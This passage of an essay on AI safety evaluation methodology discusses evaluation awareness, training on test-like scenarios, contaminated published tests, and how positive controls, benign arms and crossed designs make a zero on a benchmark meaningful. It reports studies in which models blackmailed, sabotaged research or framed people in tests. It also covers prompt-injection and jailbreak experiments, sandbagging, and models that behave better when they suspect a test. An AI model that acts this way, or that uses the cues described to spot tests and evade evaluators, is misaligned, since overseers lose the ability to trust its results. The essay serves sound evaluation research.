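In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this by giving Claude Sonnet 4 several kinds of extra training. Before the training, the model misbehaved in 22% of trials, averaged over scenarios about blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. The researchers generated thousands of similar scenarios and collected responses in which a model resisted the temptation. In some versions, they prompted that model to think about its values, so its responses explained why the act would be wrong.

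| Extra training given to Sonnet 4 | Approximate amount of text | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which a model resists | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which a model resists and discusses its values | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set of the same | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

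In the last row, a user wanted something reasonable but could get it only by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and the AI, which faced no temptation itself, gave careful advice. This training used a twenty-eighth as many tokens (the words and fragments of words that a model processes) as the larger set of similar scenarios and was just as effective in the tests.

The last two models look identical on the tests, but they differed in automated audits that Kutasov and colleagues ran on a much wider range of misbehaviour. Training on advice improved the audit results, but training on scenarios similar to the tests did not. The researchers warn that training on similar scenarios is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

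Their experiment is better evidence than a comparison of finished products, which differ in many ways at once. All the models in the table began as Sonnet 4, and the researchers changed only the extra training. They also chose starting models that Anthropic had pretrained before publishing the blackmail scenario, so those models couldn't have read about it. However, the audits were an older version of Anthropic's set, and like the tests they cover a limited range of situations, so a model could improve on both and still fail elsewhere.

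Kutasov and colleagues consider training on the test sensible for a narrow problem, such as a model's weakness to one particular jailbreak. If the aim is to stop that jailbreak, a zero on it is the result that matters. The agentic misalignment scenarios, however, are a sample from a much wider class of temptations, and nobody expects an AI to face these exact stories. Training on the sample makes it unrepresentative of that class.

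According to Kutasov and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only production models that Anthropic trained on scenarios like these. They say this training brought Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate near zero, but the model misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models in situations unlike its training. This is what one would expect if much of its improvement was specific to the tests.

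Training on similar scenarios also limits what can be concluded from the steering experiment. Steering failed to produce misconduct in the financial-crimes test, which made awareness seem a poor explanation for the zero and a general improvement seem the obvious alternative. But because the training scenarios resembled this test too, the model could have learned to resist this particular kind of temptation, whether or not it suspected a test, and steering would not change that. The experiment can therefore separate awareness from other explanations without showing whether the model behaves well in general or has only learned a narrow habit.

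### Where the awareness came from

Training on similar scenarios may also have caused some of the awareness. Anthropic generated the training scenarios artificially, and a model trained on thousands of them could learn that a story with a convenient secret and an unguarded file is probably a test. The components for fake, fictional and machine-generated content responded more strongly to the misalignment tests as training went on. In the Sonnet 4.5 system card, Anthropic says it expects the awareness to be related to safety training on behaviours like those in the tests.

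If the training worked partly by making the model more aware that it was being tested, there is no clean way to divide the credit for a zero between training and awareness. Removing the training would also remove some of the awareness, and suppressing the awareness would undo part of the training's effect.

Anthropic removed this kind of training for Opus 4.5. According to the model's system card, an early version mentioned tests less often than Sonnet 4.5 had, but the rate rose as training continued and ended at about the same level. A model can therefore become highly aware of tests without training on similar scenarios. Anthropic suspects that Opus 4.5 acquired the habit when it learned to think more carefully about why people send it particular prompts, since a test is one possible reason.

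Steering had less effect on Opus 4.5. It left the research-sabotage and financial-crimes results unchanged and slightly increased blackmail, which random directions did not affect. In the automated audits, both awareness-related and random directions increased misbehaviour, but the random ones did so by less. On the tests of sycophancy and helping to deceive users, random directions sometimes changed the scores as much as the awareness-related ones did. Anthropic infers that awareness matters less to Opus 4.5's behaviour than to Sonnet 4.5's, but acknowledges that the two experiments used somewhat different directions and tests, so this is a judgement rather than a measured difference.

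Opus 4.5 also scored 0% on the agentic misalignment tests, so a developer can evidently get a zero without training on similar scenarios. Such training may still have contributed to Sonnet 4.5's result. Either that training or the broader training behind Opus 4.5 may be enough to produce a zero, just as either a better model or weaker attacks alone prevented most of the failures in the email example.

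High test awareness has persisted in newer models. Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Anthropic found Opus 4.8 mentioned tests more often than other recent models such as Opus 4.7. One set of automated audits found the opposite, but the company seemed confident those audits were wrong.

### When the test is public

A model can also encounter a test by reading about it. Sonnet 4.5's training data included public web pages up to July 2025. Anthropic had published its account of the blackmail scenario that June, and many news sites had covered it. The model may therefore have read descriptions of the scenario, along with commentary on how badly earlier models had behaved. Anthropic hasn't measured whether this affected the result, so it is only a possible cause.

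Exposure could also make a model fail, because a model that has read many stories about treacherous AIs could imitate them. Kutasov and colleagues think this is roughly what happened with the Claude 4 models. The models' safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations. When they received a long prompt about a company, a secret and an impending shutdown, they apparently continued it as a dramatic story about an AI.

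Two of their experiments support this explanation. Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that its good behaviour was partly tied to the character it had learned to play. The researchers also trained models on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, together with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Training on stories about badly behaved AIs could plausibly have the opposite effect.

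The effect of a published prompt can be limited to wordings close to the original. Researchers rewrote an insider-trading scenario that had been public since November 2023 in 200 ways, from much shorter to much longer. They ran each version 100 times on a range of models and counted how often the model went along with the illegal trade. Llama 3.3 did so more than 85% of the time on the original wording but only about 1% of the time on much shorter versions. Qwen 3 never did so on the much shorter versions, but did about 30% of the time on versions only slightly shorter than the original. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every version.

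An evaluator who used only the short versions would have reported a rate near zero for Llama 3.3, while one who used only the original would have concluded that the model almost always helps with insider trading. The researchers suspect that the newer models' training data included the published wording. They haven't shown this, and the original authors had included a marker asking developers to leave the scenario out. Prompt length may be part of the explanation, since the older Llama 2 also misbehaved more on longer prompts but was not especially likely to do so on the published one.

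## Designing an evaluation that separates the causes

Suppose a trial compares a new headache pill with an established one, and patients in both groups recover equally fast. Both pills may work, or neither may have done anything because the headaches were mild and would have passed anyway. ICH's *Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2000), a guideline for drug regulators in the European Union, Japan and the United States, uses the term "assay sensitivity" for a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or useless one. A finding of no difference is informative only if the trial has this ability, which the headache trial may lack.

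The usual remedy is a third group of patients who take a placebo. If the established pill beats the placebo, the trial can evidently detect a working pill, and the new pill's equal performance is evidence that it works too. Without a placebo group, researchers have to argue that similar trials regularly detected the established pill's effect and that they ran this one the same way. They can't always make that argument. ICH lists depression among the conditions for which well-run trials often fail to distinguish effective drugs from a placebo.

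A benchmark score of zero most resembles a drug trial that finds no side effects. According to a guideline published by the FDA, the US drug regulator, readers of such a trial must know that the researchers would have observed the side effect if the drug had caused it. The trial should therefore ordinarily include another drug that does cause it. A positive control serves the same purpose in a benchmark.

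The guideline also warns about incentives. Careless work tends to hide a drug's effect, so a sponsor has good reason to be careful when trying to show that the drug beats a placebo, but carelessness can help a sponsor trying to show no difference. A developer hoping for a zero is in a position similar to the second sponsor's, because undelivered injections, a clumsy agent and a scorer that misses failures all lower the measured failure rate.

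### Checking that the attacks can work

The most direct positive control is to run the same test on a model known to fail. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Rashidi (2026) hid injections in the output of the first tool an agent would normally call, in 20 scenarios such as checking a calendar or summarising a financial report. Claude Haiku 4.5 never carried out the attack, while GPT-4o-mini did so in 12 scenarios with the same software and scorer. The injections could therefore work, and the scorer could record at least some successes.

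A control like this needs few trials. If a reference model fails 35% of the time, the chance of seeing no failures in 20 trials is about 0.02%, so 20 trials are enough to expose a completely broken test. Partial faults are harder to detect, because a scorer that misses half of all failures will still record plenty from a very vulnerable model. Knowing the expected rate helps, because a drop in the reference model's failure rate from 35% last month to 5% today suggests that something in the test has changed.

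Misalignment tests often don't include an attack, so the reference model has to misbehave on its own. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) describes "model organisms", which developers train to pursue sabotage or deception so they can check whether their monitoring catches it. A model trained to sabotage may do so more crudely than one that developed the tendency some other way, so a judge that catches the first could miss the second.

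Attacks that make a reference model fail may still be too weak for the model under test, so evaluators also need to try attacks of increasing strength. In the mailbox test, they might start with old injections from the internet, then use injections that recently broke similar models, and then an attacker who can revise each injection 20 times. The results are more useful than a single zero because they show roughly how much effort it takes to make the model fail.

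If the model scores zero on every rung of the ladder, the evaluators need to run a reference model on the same rungs. Otherwise, the result is as ambiguous as a drug trial that finds no difference between doses. The FDA calls that outcome usually uninformative without a placebo group, because every dose may be equally effective or equally useless.

### Asking openly for the same act

Evaluators can check whether the model was able to carry out the harmful act by removing the attacker and having the user ask for the same thing. In the mailbox test, the user might ask the assistant to send the latest bank statement to an accountant at an outside address. If the assistant sends it, that shows it can find the statement and issue a valid command, so inability is a poor explanation for its zero.

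AgentHarm, a benchmark that scores how much of each harmful task an agent completes, shows why this check matters. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran it on models from 2024 and 2025 in *Safety, or Just Capability?*. In their comparison of 18 models, Llama 3.1 8B, a small and fairly weak model, got the best safety score. The score doesn't account for whether the agent refused, so it doesn't show whether Llama declined the tasks or tried and failed to complete them. Testing it on harmless tasks with the same number of steps would help distinguish the two.

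A model may refuse an open request because the act looks dangerous, and such a refusal doesn't show whether the model could do it. The request therefore needs an innocent reason, such as one involving the accountant. The safeguard must also be off, or it may block the message. Even then, the check can overstate what the model would manage during an attack, because it would also have to switch from the user's task to the attacker's.

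### Removing the safeguard or the attack

Running the test without the safeguard or any filter from the model's provider shows how often the model fails on its own. If the model rarely fails, as in the Claude Code test, evaluators can learn more about the safeguard by testing it with a weaker model.

A benign arm runs the same tasks without the attacks to test whether the assistant does its ordinary work. In Rashidi's benign arm, Haiku called no tools in 9 of the 20 scenarios. With injections in the first tool's output, it also called none in 9, so the injections can't explain why it avoided tools. In one scenario, it answered a question about the week's meetings without opening the calendar, which meant it never read the injection but also didn't do a calendar assistant's job.

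Evaluators can also run the test on a dummy model. In R-Judge, a benchmark in which models label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe, a dummy that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.690 on the headline measure. *Safety, or Just Capability?* reports that five of 21 real models scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. On a test that counts only successful attacks, a dummy that does nothing gets a perfect score, so the result has to include the benign arm.

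The benign arm also measures how often the model does the forbidden thing unprompted. Spontaneous behaviour and false alarms can make a positive control look better than it is. If the scorer flags 10% of the reference model's trials both with and without injections, the control hasn't shown that the injections work.

*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026), a study of prompt-injection detectors, took this precaution. To test whether the injections that the detectors missed were dangerous, Biswas ran them on two small Qwen models that were summarising documents. One kind of injection told the model to use emoji, and the scorer counted any emoji as a success, though a model might add one without being told to. Biswas therefore also ran the models on the documents without injections and subtracted the rate at which the behaviour appeared. That rate was near zero, so very little of the 41% and 43%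 attack success rates came from spontaneous behaviour.

When the spontaneous rate is higher, subtraction understates the attack. Let b be the spontaneous rate and a the chance that the attack works in a trial where the behaviour would not have appeared by itself. If the attack never suppresses the behaviour, then

observed rate = b + (1 − b) × a

With b at 20% and an observed rate of 60%, subtraction gives 40 points, but a is 40/80, or 50%.

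### The same requests with and without an attack

The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, from October 2026, builds a comparison of this kind into its main result. Maple and colleagues sent 264 harmful requests to eight models, first in plain form and then rewritten with known jailbreaks. The same judge scored both sets of answers. They report

resilience gap = unsafe rate under attack − unsafe rate for plain requests

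Averaged over all models and attacks, the unsafe rate rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, but there were large differences between kinds of harm.

| Kind of request | Unsafe when plain | Unsafe under attack | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |

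Eight models each answered 24 plain requests about violent crime, so an unsafe rate of 1.56% means three unsafe answers out of 192. A benchmark with only plain requests would have made violent crime look nearly solved, but under attack the models did about as badly on it as on sexual content.

Evaluators need to report both rates, because the gap between them doesn't show how safe the model was to begin with. A model whose rate of unsafe answers rises from 1% to 5% has the same gap as one whose rate rises from 40% to 44%. A model with no unsafe answers in either condition has a gap of zero, which, like any other zero, could come from the model, the test or both.

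The selection of requests provides some assay sensitivity. Maple and colleagues kept a request only if at least two of 12 screening models had answered it unsafely, so each request is known to elicit unsafe answers from some models. From these they favoured requests that most models handled safely, which leaves room for jailbreaks to turn safe answers into unsafe ones. Because of this selection, the requests are not a random sample of harmful requests, and the percentages don't estimate how often models give unsafe answers in general.

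The design doesn't distinguish a model that resists a disguised request from one that can't read it or that rejects anything resembling a jailbreak. This uncertainty is greatest for encodings and unusual characters, which were among the least effective disguises. Sending harmless requests in the same disguises would help. A model that answers them can read the disguise and doesn't reject it on sight, so its refusals of harmful requests in that disguise would be stronger evidence that it resists them.

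### Planting failures for the scorer to find

A positive control tests the attacks and the scorer together. To test the scorer alone, evaluators can take records of clean trials, insert the harmful act into some of them, and see how many the scorer finds. In the mailbox test, they might insert an email to the attacker, a link to a shared copy of the statement, or a message with the account number spelled out in words. Variety is important because a scorer usually misses the kinds of failure that its designers didn't think of. Even if the scorer finds all of 50 planted failures, its miss rate could still be as high as 5.8%, and real failures may be harder to spot than planted ones.

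Answers that people have labelled serve the same purpose. The MLCommons judge missed 16.4% of the answers people had labelled unsafe and flagged 37.9% of those they had labelled safe. These error rates can't hold for the benchmark as a whole. A judge that flagged 37.9% of all safe answers and 83.6% of all unsafe ones would report an unsafe rate of at least 37.9% for any model, but the reported averages were 11.08% and 18.65%. The labelled answers were presumably harder to judge than most, perhaps because they all came from jailbreak attempts. An error rate measured on one set of answers is a poor basis for correcting results from a set with a different mix.

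### Reading the records

Transcripts and logs show which step of an attack failed. Rashidi's record of the tools each agent called shows that Haiku never met the injection in 9 of its 20 clean trials and could have met it in the other 11. If Haiku had obeyed as readily as GPT-4o-mini, which carried out the attack in 12 of the 18 trials where it met one, the chance of no failures in 11 trials would have been less than one in 100,000. Haiku's resistance was clearly real, but only 11 trials could have tested it, so the upper limit on its failure rate is 24%, not the 14% that 20 trials would give.

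Even 11 may be too high, because Rashidi inferred that an agent had encountered the injection from the number of tools it called, not from the text it received. GPT-4o-mini called the tools out of order in at least one scenario, and Haiku could have done the same. Searching each record for the injected text would have been more reliable.

Rashidi also moved the injections to the output of a fourth or fifth tool, and GPT-4o-mini again scored zero. Every task needed only three tools, so in 35 of these 40 trials the agent finished before reaching the injection. In the other five it kept calling tools, apparently met the injection and ignored it. Rashidi concludes that neither the benchmark's structure nor the model's resistance alone explains the whole result.

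Even when an attack reaches the model, the test may not be fair. *The blind sentinel* tested models that summarise logs. In batches of ten logs, one planted log succeeded in 60.4% of runs on average. In a batch of 100, a disguised version reached the model in every run and never succeeded. Failed delivery can't explain that zero, but the amount of surrounding text, which the evaluators chose, probably contributed to it.

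Evaluators can also learn from logs that a result didn't come from the model. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports 400 runs in which AI models tried to break into a deliberately insecure system. An earlier draft said that Claude Sonnet had often refused, but an audit found that all 91 supposed refusals were failures of Anthropic's overloaded service and that no model in the study had refused anything. Without the audit, readers would have mistaken these service failures for caution by the model.

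Transcripts have limits too, because they can't show what would have happened with a different attack, and a model may refuse without stating its reasons.

### Scenarios the model has never seen

To find out whether a model has learned a particular test, evaluators can write new scenarios and keep them private. The new scenarios may be easier or harder than the old ones, so evaluators should also run the reference model on both sets. If the tested model fails more often on the new scenarios and the reference model doesn't, familiarity with the old ones is a likely reason.

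The MLCommons benchmark is only partly private. Maple and colleagues keep the jailbreaks and rewritten requests secret, and they chose the settings for each jailbreak on about 15 separate requests that don't count towards the results. But the plain requests come from a public practice set. If a developer had trained a model on that set, the model's unsafe rate for plain requests would be too low, and the gap between that rate and its rate under jailbreaks would be too wide. Private scenarios also become less useful over time, since each use gives someone a chance to see them.

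### Crossing the controls

Changing one factor at a time shows what that factor does while the others stay fixed. A crossed, or factorial, design also tests combinations of factors. The FDA cites as an example a trial of aspirin and streptokinase, a drug that dissolves clots, in heart-attack patients. The trial showed that each drug prevented deaths independently and that their effects were additive.

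Biswas used a small crossed design to find out why detectors miss injections, varying an instruction's wording and where it appeared. The detector ProtectAI-v2 gave harmless-sounding instructions an average attack score of 0.523 when they stood alone and 0.070 inside a document. For harmful-sounding instructions, the scores were 0.226 and 0.086. Putting an instruction in a document therefore lowered its score much more when it sounded harmless.

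A document adds both ordinary text and length, so Biswas ran another control to separate their effects. The harmless-sounding instructions scored 0.007 when surrounded by 600 characters of ordinary text and 0.600 when surrounded by the same amount of meaningless padding. The ordinary text, rather than the length, was therefore hiding the instructions.

Suppose a company reports no failures in 200 trials of its email assistant. The trials used old injections, and a safeguard blocked outgoing mail containing account numbers. Each trial had a different mailbox, so the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1.5%. The evaluators then run every combination of two models, two kinds of attack (the old injections and an adaptive attacker), and the safeguard on or off. The adaptive attacker can revise an injection up to 20 times per mailbox, and the mailbox counts as a failure if any version works.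 The table gives invented failure counts out of 200 mailboxes for each combination.

| Model | Attacks | Safeguard off | Safeguard on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older reference model | Old injections | 70 (35%) | 8 (4%) |
| Older reference model | Adaptive | 176 (88%) | 52 (26%) |
| New model | Old injections | 6 (3%) | **0** |
| New model | Adaptive | 44 (22%) | 10 (5%) |

Three cells each differ from the one with the reported zero in only one respect. Using the older model gives 8 failures, using adaptive attacks gives 10, and switching off the safeguard gives 6. Even the 6 are unlikely to be due to chance, because if the safeguard did nothing, all 6 would occur in the run without it only about once in 64 times. The new model, the old injections and the safeguard therefore all helped to produce the zero, and any two of them would have kept the rate at 5% or below.

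The new model's 44 failures under adaptive attack also show that injections can reach this model, that it can send the statement, and that the scorer can record it. A cell with failures therefore needs no separate positive control, just as a drug trial that finds a difference has shown that it could detect one.

The remaining controls refine the result:

- When the user openly asked for the statement to go to an accountant, the new model sent it in 192 of 200 mailboxes, so incapacity explains very little.
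- The records show that it opened the message containing the injection in 180 of the 200 original trials and worked from subject lines in the rest. The upper limit for injections that it read is therefore 1.7%.
- The scorer found 36 of 40 planted leaks and missed four that used a shared link. The evaluators added links to the rule and rescored the stored records, which left every count in the table unchanged.
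- With no injections, the assistant summarised 190 of 200 mailboxes correctly and sent no statements to outsiders.
- On 100 new scenarios with the safeguard off, the new model failed 4 times and the reference model 33 times. Both rates are close to the original ones, so there is little sign that the new model had learned the test.

The company can now report that its assistant recorded no failures against old injections, that the model alone failed in 3% of those trials, and that an attacker with 20 attempts per mailbox succeeded in 5% of mailboxes despite the safeguard. These results are less impressive than the original zero but far more useful to a customer.

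### Which cells to keep

The full design needs 1,600 mailboxes, and each adaptive trial can take 20 attempts. On a small budget, the company could keep five cells: the one that produced the reported zero, the three that differ from it in one respect, and the one that differs in all three, where the older model faces adaptive attacks without a safeguard.

Evaluators should first run the opposite corner, the cell where all three factors differ from the original test, and ten mailboxes are enough for this. If nothing fails there, the test is broken and the other cells aren't worth running. The three cells that each change one factor from the original show whether that factor was needed. If switching off the safeguard still gives a zero, the safeguard wasn't needed for the original result. If all three cells give zero, at least two of the factors could each have kept failures near zero without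 the other, and evaluators will need to run some of the remaining cells to find out which.

One of the cells this smaller design drops is the new model under adaptive attack without the safeguard, where the failure rate was 22%. That figure matters most to anyone who plans to build a different product on the model, and they should keep that cell even if they have to drop the reference model with the safeguard on.

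Other factors, such as the harness (the software that connects a model to its tools), may also deserve a place in the design. *Boiling the Frog* (2026) tested agents in three harnesses. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite remained highly vulnerable in all of them, so its poor result wasn't specific to one. A zero from a single harness also needs to be checked in other harnesses before anyone credits it to the model.

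### Matching the claim to the controls

For each pattern of control results, the table below gives the strongest claim that a zero in 200 trials supports. The figures in these claims are invented. If several rows apply, the report should include the wording from each.

| What the controls showed | Strongest claim | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ran any controls | A description of the result | "We recorded no failures in 200 trials. We did not check that the test could record one." |
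| A model known to fail also scored zero | None about robustness | "The test found no failures even in a vulnerable model, so it cannot show whether ours is robust." |
| The scorer missed many planted failures | A weaker limit on the failure rate | "The scorer found 60% of planted failures, so the true rate could be as high as 2.5%." |
| Few attacks reached the model | Resistance in the trials where they did | "Fifteen of 200 attacks reached the model, and it resisted all 15." |
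| The model couldn't do the act when asked openly | Safe for now through incapacity | "The model could not complete the act. A more capable version might." |
| The model refused most harmless tasks | Harmless, but not shown to be discerning | "The model resisted every attack and refused 80% of harmless tasks." |
| Failures appeared without the safeguard | The complete system withstood these attacks | "The system recorded no failures with its safeguard on. The model alone failed in 3% of trials." |
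| Failures appeared on new scenarios | Good behaviour on the familiar scenarios | "The model never failed on the published scenarios and failed on 6% of new ones." |
| Failures appeared under stronger attacks | Resistance to the weaker attacks | "The model resisted all the old injections. An attacker with 20 attempts succeeded in 22% of mailboxes." |
| Failures rose when evaluators removed signs of a test | Good behaviour in recognisable tests | "The model failed in 4% of trials when the scenario looked more realistic." |
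| The model alone scored zero on every rung, and all other controls came out well | Robustness to attackers of this strength | "The model recorded no failures against an attacker with 20 attempts, who broke the reference model in 88% of mailboxes." |

The result in the second row is no evidence that the tested model is vulnerable.

### Objections to the controls

A reference model that fails the test serves as a positive control, showing that the scenarios and the scorer can work. It can't replace the ladder, because an attack that breaks one model can be useless against another. An older model from the same family is often a good choice because it is likely to use the same tool format. Evaluators could also train a copy of the tested model to obey injections, which would expose a fault that affects only that model's software.

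The choice of reference model can also bias the results. The FDA warns that a drug trial favours the new drug if many of its patients have already failed to respond to the old one. Attacks that evaluators collected by breaking the reference model favour the tested model in the same way, so it is better to collect them on a third model.

Nobody knows the strongest possible attack, so no finite test can prove that a model would withstand every attacker. Evaluators therefore have to state what the attacker could do and how many attempts it had. It helps to plot failures against the number of attempts. If the curve is still rising at the last attempt, the reported rate depends heavily on how many attempts were allowed. A model that never fails has no curve to plot, but evaluators can report how much effort it took to break other models.

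The cost of crossing is a stronger objection to adaptive attacks than to controls in general. Rashidi spent less than 36 US cents on 460 trials of two small models, including the benign arm and the vulnerable model. Large models and attackers with many attempts cost far more. But an evaluator with the budget for 200 trials of a large model can also afford 20 of a reference model, and reading the records requires no new trials.

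Evaluation awareness is the hardest problem. A reference model can't stand in for the tested model, because it may not recognise the test or may not behave differently if it does. Open requests are also less reliable, since a model that suspects a test might hide what it can do, which is known as sandbagging. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) raises this risk and doubts that looking inside the model will resolve the problem, just as understanding how a virus works isn't enough to predict how it will spread through a population. Steering can reduce awareness but may leave some of it in place.

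Evaluators can still vary realism as another factor. They might build one set of mailboxes from obviously artificial messages and another from real correspondence, used with permission. If the model fails equally often in both, its behaviour probably doesn't depend much on how artificial the messages look. They could also train a model organism to misbehave only when it classifies its situation as real use. If it misbehaves during the test, the scenarios were realistic enough for that model, though a more perceptive one might still recognise them as artificial.
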